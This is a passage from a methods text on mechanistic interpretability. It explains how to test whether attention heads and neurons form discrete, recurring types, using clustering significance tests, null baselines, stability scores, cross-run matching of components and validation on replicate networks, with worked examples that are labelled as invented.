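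*Significance analysis for clustering with single-cell RNA-sequencing data* (Grabski, Street and Irizarry, 2023) uses simulation instead. At each branch of a tree, the method fits a statistical model of a single population to the cells, simulates new data from that model and clusters the simulated data. It keeps the split only if the real clusters are better separated than the simulated ones.

These rules differ in what they assume by default and in what kind of mistake they limit:

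| Rule | Null hypothesis | Error controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Gene score (Tasic and colleagues) | A given gene is equally active in both clusters | False positives among genes, but not false splits |
| Co-clustering rule (Tasic and colleagues) | None | None |
| 75% accuracy (Olah and colleagues) | None | None |
| Simulated single population (Grabski, Street and Irizarry) | All cells at the branch come from one population | The chance of making any false split in the tree |
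| CHOIR (Sant and colleagues) | The two clusters are no easier to tell apart than two random groups of the same cells | The chance of making any false split, using a 5% level divided by the number of comparisons |

Sant and colleagues compared CHOIR with 14 other methods. On 25 simulated datasets that each contained a single population, only CHOIR, the method of Grabski, Street and Irizarry, and one other consistently avoided splitting the population. On a real mixture of 190 cancer cell lines, only CHOIR separated all the lines. According to Sant and colleagues, the Grabski method missed some splits because it works only from the top of the tree down. A broad group can contain so much variation that its first split isn't significant, and the method then never tests the finer ones.

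None of the rules limits how often a real split is missed, which is a particular risk for rare types. SigClust, an older test, checks whether the data could have come from a single bell-shaped cloud. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) shows that it has very little power when the clusters differ greatly in size. Induction heads are often rare, as they were in the protein model ESM-3. Researchers should therefore add artificial clusters of various sizes to their data and record the smallest the chosen test can detect.

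When a dataset has several batches, CHOIR compares only cells from the same batch, and it merges two clusters if too few of their cells come from a shared batch. Treating each model as a batch would prevent clusters that merely reflect differences between models. But it would also merge any type that exists in only one model into another cluster, so researchers should list the merges made because too few components came from a shared model.

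### Why testing on the same data is circular

Suppose 50 heads have induction scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. A researcher splits them at 0.5 and compares the average scores of the two halves with a standard t-test. The averages are about 0.25 and 0.75, and the p-value is less than one in a trillion. Splitting the heads by score guaranteed this difference, so the test provides no evidence about whether there are two kinds of head.

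Biologists call this "double-dipping". *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* warns that when an algorithm creates too many clusters, testing for differences between them exaggerates their significance and leads to false discoveries. The gene score used by Tasic and colleagues is susceptible to this problem because it compares clusters on the same gene data that produced them. The high threshold makes splits harder to obtain, but the p-values used to calculate the score are still unreliable.

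To solve the problem, the researcher needs to hold back some of the measurements rather than some of the heads. Testing held-back heads requires assigning them to clusters using the same scores, so the two groups will again differ in those scores.

One option is to cluster heads by their scores on one set of texts and test the difference between clusters on another. Biologists can do something similar with "count splitting", which divides each cell's gene counts into two parts, one for clustering and one for testing. Sandmann (2025) notes in *CHOIR* that the software supports this. Testing on separate data eliminates splits that come only from measurement noise, but not cuts through real continuous variation, because a head that scores high on the first set of texts will usually score high on the second.

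Testing the clusters on a different kind of measurement is more informative. Sant and colleagues clustered 159,827 human blood cells by gene activity, then checked whether neighbouring clusters differed in the proteins on their surfaces. If they didn't, the clusters were probably too fine. Tasic and colleagues injected viruses into various brain regions to label neurons whose long fibres reached those regions, then clustered the cells without using this information. Of three types of deep-layer neurons in a frontal area, two projected to the thalamus and the third to the medulla. For attention heads, the effects of ablation can serve as the separate measurement.

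A difference in such a test shows that the clustering captured something real, but it doesn't show that the heads form two distinct groups. If ablating heads with higher induction scores does more harm, the average harm will also differ between the top and bottom halves of a smooth range of scores.

### Why stable clusters may still be arbitrary

High co-clustering rates show that a cluster doesn't depend on a few cells or heads, but not that it is a distinct type, because an algorithm can make the same arbitrary cut every time.

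The simplest case is k-means with two clusters, applied to many points spread evenly between 0 and 1. The algorithm minimises the average squared distance between each point and the centre of its cluster. A cut at t leaves pieces of length t and 1 − t. The average squared distance within a piece is its length squared divided by 12, and the piece contains a share of the points equal to its length, so the total is

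cost(t) = t³/12 + (1 − t)³/12

The mean squared distance to the cluster center is lowest at t = 1/2, where it is 1/48, a quarter of its value with one cluster. With 1,000 points, the cuts in different 80% subsets typically differ by less than 0.01, and about 99% of the points stay on the same side. The co-clustering rate is therefore close to 1 within each half and close to 0 between the halves. The two clusters easily pass the co-clustering rule, although a point at 0.49 barely differs from one at 0.51.

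A classifier has the same weakness. If trained on some of these points, it would place nearly all the others on the correct side of the cut. That accuracy would pass the 75% rule. It would also beat the roughly 50% expected with shuffled labels, so CHOIR would reject its null hypothesis too. CHOIR left the simulated single populations whole, but that doesn't show how it treats a long gradient. Sant and colleagues describe clusters as stand-ins for a highly continuous biological landscape, and suggest that in some cases researchers add methods that model gradual change.

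In *Clustering stability*, a review of the theory, von Luxburg (2010) explains that stability depends on whether one solution is clearly better than the alternatives. If the data contain three groups, two of them close together, and the researcher requests two clusters, an ideal version of k-means with enough data always combines the close pair. The result is perfectly stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. If the three groups are equally far apart, several solutions are equally good, and small changes in the sample determine which one k-means returns. Stability can therefore reflect the symmetry of the data more than the number of groups.

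The theory also explains why the method often works. In *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, von Luxburg (2009) found that the most stable number of clusters is often the true one if the groups are well separated and the algorithm starts from suitable centres. But a taxonomy has to establish whether heads form well-separated groups, so it can't assume that they do. Low stability is therefore a good reason to reject a clustering, but a stable clustering still needs further tests.

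This also applies to existing results for heads. Guan and colleagues' four clusters of BERT heads were stable on random halves of the data, but they could still be regions of one continuous distribution.

Comparing stability with a null baseline helps if the baseline is suitable. Von Luxburg notes that instability tends to rise with the number of clusters even in data without groups, so choosing the most stable number favours having few clusters. A common correction is to shuffle each measurement separately across the data points, cluster the shuffled data, and divide the instability of the real data by that of the shuffled data. However, shuffling also removes the correlations between measurements, so if several scores rise together along a gradient, the real data will look more structured than the shuffled data even though there are no groups.

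A better baseline for heads is artificial data drawn from a single-peaked distribution with the same averages, spreads and correlations as the real measurements. Both datasets need to go through the same clustering procedure. Induction scores are often skewed, with most heads near zero and a few far above. Unless researchers transform such scores before fitting the distribution, for instance by taking logarithms, they could mistake a long tail for a second group.

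### Testing for gaps between groups

If two types are discrete, few components should lie between them. Tasic and colleagues tested this on 1,404 neurons from layer 4 of the visual cortex. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had divided such cells into three types, with many cells in between. With more cells and better gene detection, the new procedure found only one type. The two ends of that type differed from each other about as much as the type differed from its neighbour.

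The team took 50 cells from each end of this range and trained a random forest to tell them apart. They then applied it to the remaining cells, recording the probability that each belonged to one end rather than the other. Discrete types should give probabilities near 0 or 1, while a gradient should give many values in between. The team made the same comparison between the layer 4 type and two other types, and used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure how far each set of probabilities departed from an even spread:

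| Comparison | P-value | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Two ends of the layer 4 type | 0.000026 | Gradient |
| Layer 4 type and a neighbouring type | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | Stronger departure from an even spread |
| Layer 4 type and a more distant type | Too small to calculate | Two clear peaks, so the types are discrete |

Even the gradient departed significantly from a uniform spread, so a small p-value doesn't establish that there are two types. With several hundred cells, the test can detect minor unevenness. The researcher has to check whether the distribution has two peaks with a gap between them.

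*Learning to cluster neuronal function* (Nellen, Turishcheva et al., 2025) starts with neural networks that predict how each neuron in a mouse's visual cortex responds to images. The neurons share most of the network, but each also has its own vector of weights, which describes what it responds to. In earlier studies, these vectors hadn't formed clear clusters, either because there were no discrete types or because the models had failed to reveal them.

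To find out, the team trained the models with a bias towards clusters. After some ordinary training, they added a second term to the quantity being minimised:

total loss = prediction loss + β × clustering loss

The clustering loss uses q_ij, the estimated probability that neuron i belongs to cluster j. It pulls these probabilities towards a sharper version of themselves:

p_ij = (q_ij² / f_j) / Σ_k (q_ik² / f_k), where f_j = Σ_i q_ij

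With two clusters of equal size, a neuron with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets targets of 0.94 and 0.06. Dividing by f_j prevents large clusters from dominating. Training updates the cluster centres and spreads, and β sets the strength of the bias.

If discrete types exist, this pressure should separate them without making the predictions worse. Models trained from different seeds should also agree most on the groupings when the number of clusters is correct. Nellen and colleagues measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones.

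They first tried the method on marmoset retinal cells, which biologists already agree fall into discrete types. For a retina with four labelled types, agreement between seeds reached 0.96, and the clusters closely matched those types, including one with only five cells. The model still predicted responses well.

Nellen and colleagues tried 5 to 60 clusters for neurons in the mouse visual cortex. The bias roughly doubled the agreement between seeds, but agreement did not clearly peak at any number of clusters. When they increased β beyond 10,000, predictions became worse and agreement stopped improving, yet the clusters looked increasingly clean in two-dimensional maps of the neurons. They conclude that the strong bias created these clusters by erasing real differences between neurons, and that the neurons probably form a functional continuum.

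This is good evidence against a few well-separated types but weaker evidence against many fine ones, since the labelled retina had only four types and earlier estimates for the mouse visual cortex ranged from 20 to 50. Types nested at several levels might also produce no single peak. A test on data with 30 known types would show whether the method can detect that many.

To apply this design to heads, researchers could train a predictor network to read a text and predict where each head attends, using mostly shared weights and one vector per head. They would repeat the training from several seeds, with different values of β and different numbers of clusters. If heads form discrete types, agreement between the runs should peak with no loss of accuracy on new text. The bias must apply only to the predictor, because adding it to the language model's own training could create the types it was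 supposed to detect.

The experiment would need two controls. Researchers could check that the method finds known types by applying it to replicates of a small match-and-copy model, whose heads become either previous-token or induction heads. They could also apply it to artificial heads that mix two behaviours in every proportion, which it shouldn't divide into separate types. The number of heads may be a limitation. The mouse data covered thousands of neurons, so researchers would probably need a large model or many replicates.

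### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a clustering procedure returns two neighbouring candidate clusters, one of 20 heads that mostly copy single tokens and one of 30 heads that mostly copy whole words. The researcher reruns the procedure 100 times, each time with 80% of the heads and a new sample of texts. For the null baseline, the researcher draws 1,000 artificial sets of 50 heads from a single continuous cloud and splits each set into two clusters the same way.

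To measure classifier accuracy, the researcher repeatedly draws 20 of the 30 heads in the larger cluster, so that both clusters have equal weight. The classifier trains on half the heads from each cluster and predicts which cluster the others belong to. The researcher also draws a line between the centres of the two clusters and counts the heads that fall in its middle third. The table shows two possible outcomes, and all the numbers are invented.

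| Result | Outcome A | Outcome B | Null baseline (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-clustering rate within the 20-head cluster | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Co-clustering rate within the 30-head cluster | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Co-clustering rate between the clusters | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Classifier accuracy | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Classifier accuracy with shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads in the middle third | 1 | 11 | 10 |
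| Artificial sets with no more heads there than the real data | 0 of 1,000 | 712 of 1,000 | |
| Verdict | Two categories | One category with a gradient | |

The co-clustering rule keeps the clusters apart in both cases. In outcome A, they would merge only if the rate between them exceeded 0.92 − 0.25 = 0.67, and in outcome B only if it exceeded 0.65. The classifier also passes the 75% rule and beats the shuffled labels in both outcomes. A researcher who used only these rules would report two types either way.

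The artificial data distinguish the two outcomes. In outcome A, none of the 1,000 artificial sets has as few heads in the middle third as the real data. Counting the real data as one more set gives a p-value of 1/1,001, or about 0.001. If the taxonomy involves 40 such comparisons, the corrected threshold is 0.05/40 = 0.00125, so the result narrowly passes. With only 500 artificial sets, the smallest possible p-value would have been about 0.002, and no split could have passed.

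The researcher then tests outcome A on texts not used in the clustering. In the first cluster, 17 of the 20 heads (85%) pass a test for copying single tokens, compared with 3 of the 30 (10%) in the second. These shares meet the on/off criterion. Two other measurements, including one of where the heads attend, also meet it, so the researcher treats the clusters as two separate candidate categories.

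In outcome B, the clusters are no better separated than two halves of a continuous cloud. That alone doesn't prove a gradient, because 50 heads may be too few to reveal a small gap. The researcher measures the heads again on new texts, and their positions along the line correlate at 0.9 with the original ones, so the differences between heads are real. The researcher then adds 100 heads from further training runs, and another 21 fall in the middle third, where a gap should have appeared if there were two types.

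The researcher should then keep a single category and record each head's position along the line as a score. If the correlation had been close to zero, the researcher should still have kept the single category but treated the positions as noise. Someone who needs separate groups for an experiment can still compare heads from the two ends, as long as they describe the groups as the ends of a range and give the cutoffs.

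## Matching components across training runs

Clustering groups similar heads, but it doesn't show whether a particular head would form again if someone retrained the network. Researchers can test this by looking for each component's counterpart in other training runs, called replicates. A component's address doesn't carry over between runs, so researchers have to choose the counterpart by similarity, using one of several rules.

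### Three rules for pairing components

Let s(i, j) be the similarity between component i in run A and component j in run B.

| Rule | Which pairs it makes |
|---|---|
| Best match | i goes with the j that has the largest s(i, j) |
| Mutual best match | i goes with j only if each is the other's best match |
| One-to-one assignment | Every i gets a different partner π(i), chosen so that Σ_i s(i, π(i)) is as large as possible |

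With these invented similarities, all three rules give different results:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A3 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, so it can't show that run A may have two such heads where run B has one. Mutual best match pairs A1 with B1 and leaves A2 unmatched, even though A2 has a similarity of 0.90 to B1. It also pairs A3 with B3, whose similarity is only 0.45, because neither has a better option. One-to-one assignment pairs A2 with B1 and A1 with B2. A1 is no longer paired with its closest match, but total similarity rises from 1.70 to 2.20.

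*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared best match with one-to-one assignment on four image-recognition networks trained from different starting weights. The two rules agreed for most neurons that had a close counterpart. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent faces and another only five. One-to-one assignment would then pair five of the six with similar neurons and give the sixth an almost unrelated partner.

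Mutual best match is a popular filter. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) used it on image models to discard noisy matches. It also tends to raise the reported similarity. For two autoencoders trained from different seeds, *SharedSAE* (2026) reports 0.770 with best match and 0.871 with mutual best match.

Two components from different training runs can be each other's best match by chance. Suppose two layers have n heads each, and the similarities between their heads are independent random numbers. A given pair has the highest value in both its row and its column with probability 1/(2n − 1), so the expected number of mutual matches is n²/(2n − 1). For layers of 12 heads, that is about six, so half the heads would seem to have a counterpart even if none did. Matching heads by mutual best match therefore requires a null baseline or a minimum similarity.

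Chance seems to matter less for neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compared two runs of Pythia-160M, which has 36,864 neurons. It found 3,156 mutual best matches after training and only 97 between the same networks before training. In comparisons between different model families, only about 20 to 100 matches remained when one model's activations were shuffled across text positions. These baselines are far below what the formula predicts, presumably because a few neurons are the best match for many others.

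Researchers also have to decide which layers to search for a component's counterpart. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads appeared at about the same point in training across Pythia runs, but in different places in the network. A search limited to the same layer could miss some of these counterparts. Searching every layer avoids this, but comparing more candidates also produces more chance resemblances.

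### A stability score for attention heads

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) applied best match to the heads of more than 1,200 networks. They trained 50 networks for each of 24 configurations, which covered every combination of two, four or eight layers, eight or 16 heads per layer, feed-forward layers or none, and Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. They also trained GPT-2 small five times with each optimiser.

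To score head i in one run, they did the following:

1. For each of 100 prompts, turn the attention patterns of head i and a candidate head j into two long lists of numbers, and compute their cosine similarity.
2. Average over the prompts to get s(i, j).
3. In each other run, take the highest s(i, j) among the heads in the same layer.
4. Average these maxima over the other N − 1 runs.

In symbols, with n standing for each of the other runs:

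S_i = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ_n max_j s_n(i, j)

Suppose there are four runs with four heads per layer, and we want to score one head in run 1. On three prompts, its similarity to the first head in run 2 is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.88, for an average of 0.91. This average and the others in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
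| Run 3 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Run 4 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The stability score is (0.91 + 0.88 + 0.74) / 3, or about 0.84. The head has a clear counterpart in runs 2 and 3, but in run 4 two heads are almost tied, and another set of prompts could easily reverse their order. The score is the same whether run 4 has two near-copies of the head, splits its function between two heads, or has no real counterpart.

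When two heads in one training run both match a head from another, comparing the two candidates would help show whether they are near-copies or share the original head's job. Near-copies should closely resemble each other, while heads that share the job should each match the original on different prompts. Researchers should report the best candidate's match score along with its lead over the second-best. They can also resample the prompts to see how often the best match changes.

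### What Bali and colleagues found

In the eight-layer model with eight heads per layer and feed-forward layers, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Other architectures had a similar dip. In models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the network, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was larger than in shallower models.

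When the team allowed matches from any layer, scores rose slightly but the dip remained, so it doesn't come only from searching a single layer. Most heads still matched a head at the same depth, though heads in the middle layers matched neighbouring layers more often. Li and colleagues had found a similar pattern in image networks, where neurons in the first of five convolutional layers were easiest to match and those in the fourth were hardest.

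AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, substantially improved stability compared with Adam in the eight- and 12-layer models with feed-forward layers and in all the models without them. The quality of predictions hardly changed. Bali and colleagues suspected that large weights cause instability, because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. This correlation was negative in all 18 architectures with at least four layers, but its size ranged from 0.03 to 0.96. The comparison of optimisers is better evidence, though it doesn't prove that weight size is the reason. Whatever the reason, the number of heads with counterparts depends partly on the training method, not only on the architecture and data.

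The residual stream was more stable across runs than the heads. The team compared it using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether prompts with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in another. A plausible explanation is that different runs distribute computation differently among heads but produce much the same total. However, CKA is unaffected by rotations of the stream and doesn't require pairing any components, so a CKA of 0.9 isn't equivalent to a stability score of 0.9. The result supports the explanation but doesn't show how much more stable the stream is.

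Bali and colleagues also ablated each head in one run of each model and measured how much worse the predictions became. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy, but they tended to become more negative with depth, which would mean that unstable heads matter relatively more in later layers. With only eight heads in a layer, a single correlation must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. This evidence is too weak to establish Bali and colleagues' suggestion that the most critical components may be the hardest to replicate.

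### What a high score shows

The stability score has no null baseline, and attention patterns can be similar for reasons unrelated to a head's function, such as attention sinks. Suppose that at each position, two heads both give 80% of their attention to the first token and the remaining 20% to one other token, which is different for each head. Over a long text, their cosine similarity is about 0.64 / 0.68, or 0.94.

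Attention sinks may be particularly common with the prompts used here, which were varied passages of 15 to 80 tokens written by a chatbot. An induction head is mostly inactive when nothing in the text repeats, so it may attend mainly to the first token and match any other inactive head.

Short prompts also inflate similarity. The team cut 20 prompts to lengths between five and 50 tokens, and stability fell sharply as the length increased. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but part of the fall may be simple arithmetic. Compare a head that spreads its attention evenly with a perfect previous-token head. For a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

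√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

The similarity between the two heads' attention patterns is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50, although both heads behave the same way in each case. The first few tokens have so few positions to attend to that even unrelated heads' patterns must partly overlap.

Another check is whether a head resembles the other heads in its own layer. Bali and colleagues found that heads were most alike in early and late layers and most distinctive in the middle layers. Stability across runs follows the same pattern. If all eight heads in a layer behave alike, each will have an excellent match in every other run, but it will match the other seven candidates nearly as well. A score of 1.0 in the first layer therefore doesn't show that eight distinct types recur, because the layer could contain a single type with eight members.

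Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the head's similarity to its closest layer-mate in the same run:

distinctness of i = S_i − max_k s(i, k), where k is any other head in the same layer and run

An early head with a stability score of 0.97 and a layer-mate at 0.96 has a distinctness of only 0.01 (0.97 − 0.96). A middle-layer head with a score of 0.70 whose closest layer-mate is at 0.35 has a distinctness of 0.35 (0.70 − 0.35), so its counterparts are much easier to identify even though its score is lower. Bali and colleagues averaged over all layer-mates instead of taking the closest, which can hide a single near-copy of a head.

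A type of head can recur across training runs even when its individual heads have low distinctness. Two induction heads in one layer may be so similar that neither has its own counterpart in another run, but every run may still contain induction heads. To find out whether a type recurs, researchers have to test it as a whole.

A low stability score can also be misleading. The score compares only attention patterns, so relying on it could miss a counterpart that copies the same information from different places, or wrongly match a head that copies different information. Researchers should repeat the matching with measurements of the OV circuit before concluding that a head does or doesn't recur.

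### Universal neurons

Research on matching neurons across runs of a language model builds largely on *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), by Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues. They used five training runs each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one run, they searched all layers of the other four runs for the neuron with the most strongly correlated activations. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so each pair of runs required nearly 10 billion correlations.

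They then subtracted a baseline:

excess correlation of i = average over the other runs of [max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ′(i, j)]

ρ is the correlation between two neurons. To compute ρ′, the team replaced the neurons in each layer of the other run with random mixtures of those neurons, which is roughly a rotation of the layer. The mixtures contain much the same information, but none of them is one of the original neurons. The team called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

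The baseline is necessary because the highest of many correlations tends to be high even if all the neurons are unrelated. Suppose the correlations between unrelated neurons follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 12 would average about 0.16, but the highest of 98,304 would average about 0.44. More text doesn't solve this. With 100 million tokens, random sampling error is tiny, but unrelated neurons can still have real correlations, for instance because both respond to common words or to the start of a text.

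Different baselines rule out different explanations for a match:

| Baseline | What stays the same | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated layer (Gurnee and colleagues) | Most of the layer's information and the number of candidates | A match that any direction in the layer could produce |
| Shuffled inputs (Dravid and colleagues) | Each neuron's range of activations and the number of candidates | A match that doesn't depend on responding to the same text |
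| Untrained networks (Dravid and colleagues) | The architecture and the text | A match that needs no learning |
| Layer-mates (for heads) | The run, the layer and the text | A general resemblance among the layer's heads |

In one run of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons were universal, a little over 1%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small, and Gurnee and colleagues couldn't explain why it was so much higher there. They acknowledge that no threshold for universality is principled, but the matches were at least consistent. For universal neurons, the highest correlation found in any of the other runs exceeded the lowest by only 0.105 on average.

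Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that respond to one specific thing. After inspecting many of them by hand, the team wrote several hundred automated tests and described these families:

| Family | What activates the neuron |
|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet (a subclass of unigram) | A particular letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it |
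| Previous-token | A property of the preceding token, such as containing a comma |
| Position | The token's place in the text |
| Syntax | A grammatical feature, such as negation or a plural |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical abstracts or places in Japan |

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" also groups neurons by their effects. Prediction neurons make a set of related tokens more likely, and suppression neurons make such a set less likely. In all five runs of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them near the end. Other neurons adjust the model's confidence or effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend more to the first token.

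These families describe only neurons that the team had already selected because they recurred across runs. More than 95% of the neurons in each model were not universal. The number of universal neurons also overstates how many different kinds there are, because many are near-duplicates. Alphabet neurons covered 18 of the 26 letters, with several neurons for some letters, and 105 neurons responded to the marker at the start of a text. Best-match pairing allows these duplicates because several neurons in one run can share a partner in another.

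### When universal neurons appear and what they do

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five runs of GPT-2 small through training. It used 5 million tokens and compared one run with each of the others separately. A neuron therefore qualified if its excess correlation with just one other run was above 0.5, a looser requirement than a high average over four.

| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
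|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons rose slightly with training at every threshold, but it depended far more on the choice of threshold. More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints, and over 90% did in the last two layers.

Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but their first checkpoint was already a quarter of the way through training. Dravid and colleagues looked earlier in Pythia-160M, using mutual best match, and found that many matches appeared very early but didn't last. There were 5,192 matches after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, 2,905 after 10,000, and roughly 3,200 from step 25,000 onwards.

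When Nandan and colleagues ablated all universal neurons, the model's predictions changed substantially, and removing those in the first layer had a disproportionately large effect. They also report that ablating all the non-universal neurons changed very little. Taken literally, this would mean that removing about 94% of the neurons hardly affects the model, which is implausible. Without a control group with the same number of neurons from the same layers, the comparison can't show how much more a typical universal neuron matters. Dravid and colleagues also report that ablating the neurons they matched sharply reduces performance.

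### Similar organisation with different heads

Individual components can be hard to match even if the networks are organised similarly. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four training runs of a small model with two attention layers, 16 heads and no feed-forward layers. They computed a "susceptibility" for every head on each token in context. Roughly, this measures whether small changes to the head's weights that make the model worse overall also make it worse at predicting that token. A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it favours something else.

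Each token has 16 numbers. The team used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions, to map about 260,000 tokens. Tokens lie close together if the heads affect them in similar ways, so the map shows how the heads collectively sort text, not how similar the heads are to one another.

The four maps looked very similar, with word beginnings, word endings, numbers and repeated sequences each in much the same region in every run. But an earlier analysis of the same runs had shown that the heads responsible for this arrangement differed between runs. The table gives each head's layer and number, counting from zero.

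| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Head indices are expected to differ between runs, but the number of induction heads also differs, and this affects matching. Run 1 has two induction heads and run 2 has one, so a one-to-one assignment between them would have to pair one of run 1's induction heads with a head that does something else. All four runs contain induction heads, but some of these heads have no separate counterpart in another run.

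The similarity of the maps is weaker evidence than it looks. In the first run, about 95% of the variation in susceptibilities lies along a single dimension, which measures how far the heads as a whole favour or oppose a token. That alone could explain why the maps are all long and thin. Wang and colleagues also judged the similarity by eye, and UMAP can distort distances. The separation by kind of token is more informative, because it was largely absent early in training and so isn't simply a property of the text. However, a group of spaces and line breaks separated from the other tokens during training in only the first two of the four runs.

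*Logic Before Language* (2026) gives some further evidence that large-scale structure is stable. It reports that, when a model was trained from three seeds, much the same pairs of layers resembled each other in every run. However, the model's layers had first been trained on formal derivations, so the runs may have had more in common than ordinary replicates do.

### Public replicates and how many a claim needs

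Anyone can test a proposed type on replicates that other researchers have already trained. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs to the existing one at each of five model sizes, and describes several earlier sets of replicates.

| Set | Runs | Model size | Saved stages of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali and colleagues | 50 for each of 24 architectures, and 5 for each of 2 | Up to 124 million parameters | Trained weights |
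| PolyPythias | 10 at each of 5 sizes | 14 to 410 million parameters | 154 per run |
| Stanford's GPT-2 runs | 5 at each of 2 sizes | 124 and 355 million parameters | 600 per run |
| MultiBERTs | 25 | BERT-base | Final weights, plus 28 earlier stages for 5 runs |

None of these models is close in size to current commercial models. Researchers have trained ten replicates of Llama-2-7B but haven't released them.

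Replicate training runs can differ in their starting weights, in the order of their training data, or in both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models for each option. The standard deviation of the final loss (prediction error) was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Either source alone therefore produces nearly as much variation in loss as both together. The same may not hold for heads and neurons, so studies should state which source they varied.

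The number of runs limits what a study can claim. If a type appears in all n runs, the true share of runs that develop it could still be as low as 0.05^(1/n), at 95% confidence:

| Runs, all of which contain the type | Lowest plausible share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 50 | 94% |

Two runs are enough to show that a type can recur. The GPT-2 sets provide at most five runs at either size, and finding the type in all five only just supports the claim that it recurs in most runs. To claim that at least 90% of runs develop it, researchers need to find it in 29 out of 29 runs. They must count separate runs rather than pairs, because pairs that share a run aren't independent. Fifty runs form 1,225 pairs, but researchers should still calculate uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

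Unusual runs can also distort results from a small set. Of the ten PolyPythias runs with 410 million parameters, van der Wal and colleagues identified two as outliers, both with sudden spikes in loss during training. A random choice of three runs from the ten would have a 53% chance of including at least one outlier. Researchers should check each run's loss and accuracy first, and report results both with and without the outliers.

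## Testing and redefining categories with several networks

A head with a high stability score has a close counterpart in other training runs, but its category may not exist there. Suppose four heads in run A have values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 on some measurement, and four heads in run B have values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Every head is within 0.1 of a head in the other run. But the largest gap between values splits run A's heads into two pairs, and run B's into a single head and a group of three. Someone who had seen only run A would propose two categories that don't exist in run B.

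A category found in one network is therefore best treated as a prediction about the next. Before measuring the new network, researchers should fix the diagnostic test and cutoff and decide what would count as failure. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows much of this plan for heads that may help a model settle the meaning of ambiguous words. Its main analysis found candidates in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. The study then ran the same procedure on nine random seeds of Pythia-14M, at all 154 saved stages of training, to see whether candidates arise at similar times and places. Neuroscientists have tested thousands of categories at once in this way in fruit fly brains.

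### Testing 5,235 types on a second brain

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. The hemibrain is a connectome of about half the brain of one female fly. Researchers sorted its neurons by shape into 5,235 types. About 90% of these were new, and the evidence for these new types came from one side of one animal's brain.

*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin et al., 2024) tested these types on FlyWire, a connectome of another female fly's whole brain, with 139,255 neurons. A type passed if the researchers could find a distinct group of neurons with the same properties on both sides of the new brain.

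Individual neurons matched extremely well. The team aligned the two brains, scored how similar the neurons' shapes were, and checked a random sample of the best matches by eye. From this sample they estimated that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a very similar neuron in FlyWire. The types did much worse:

| Result | Types | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Found unambiguously | 2,920 | 56% |
| Found, but only after merging or splitting | 664 | 13% |
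| Not found | 1,651 | 32% |

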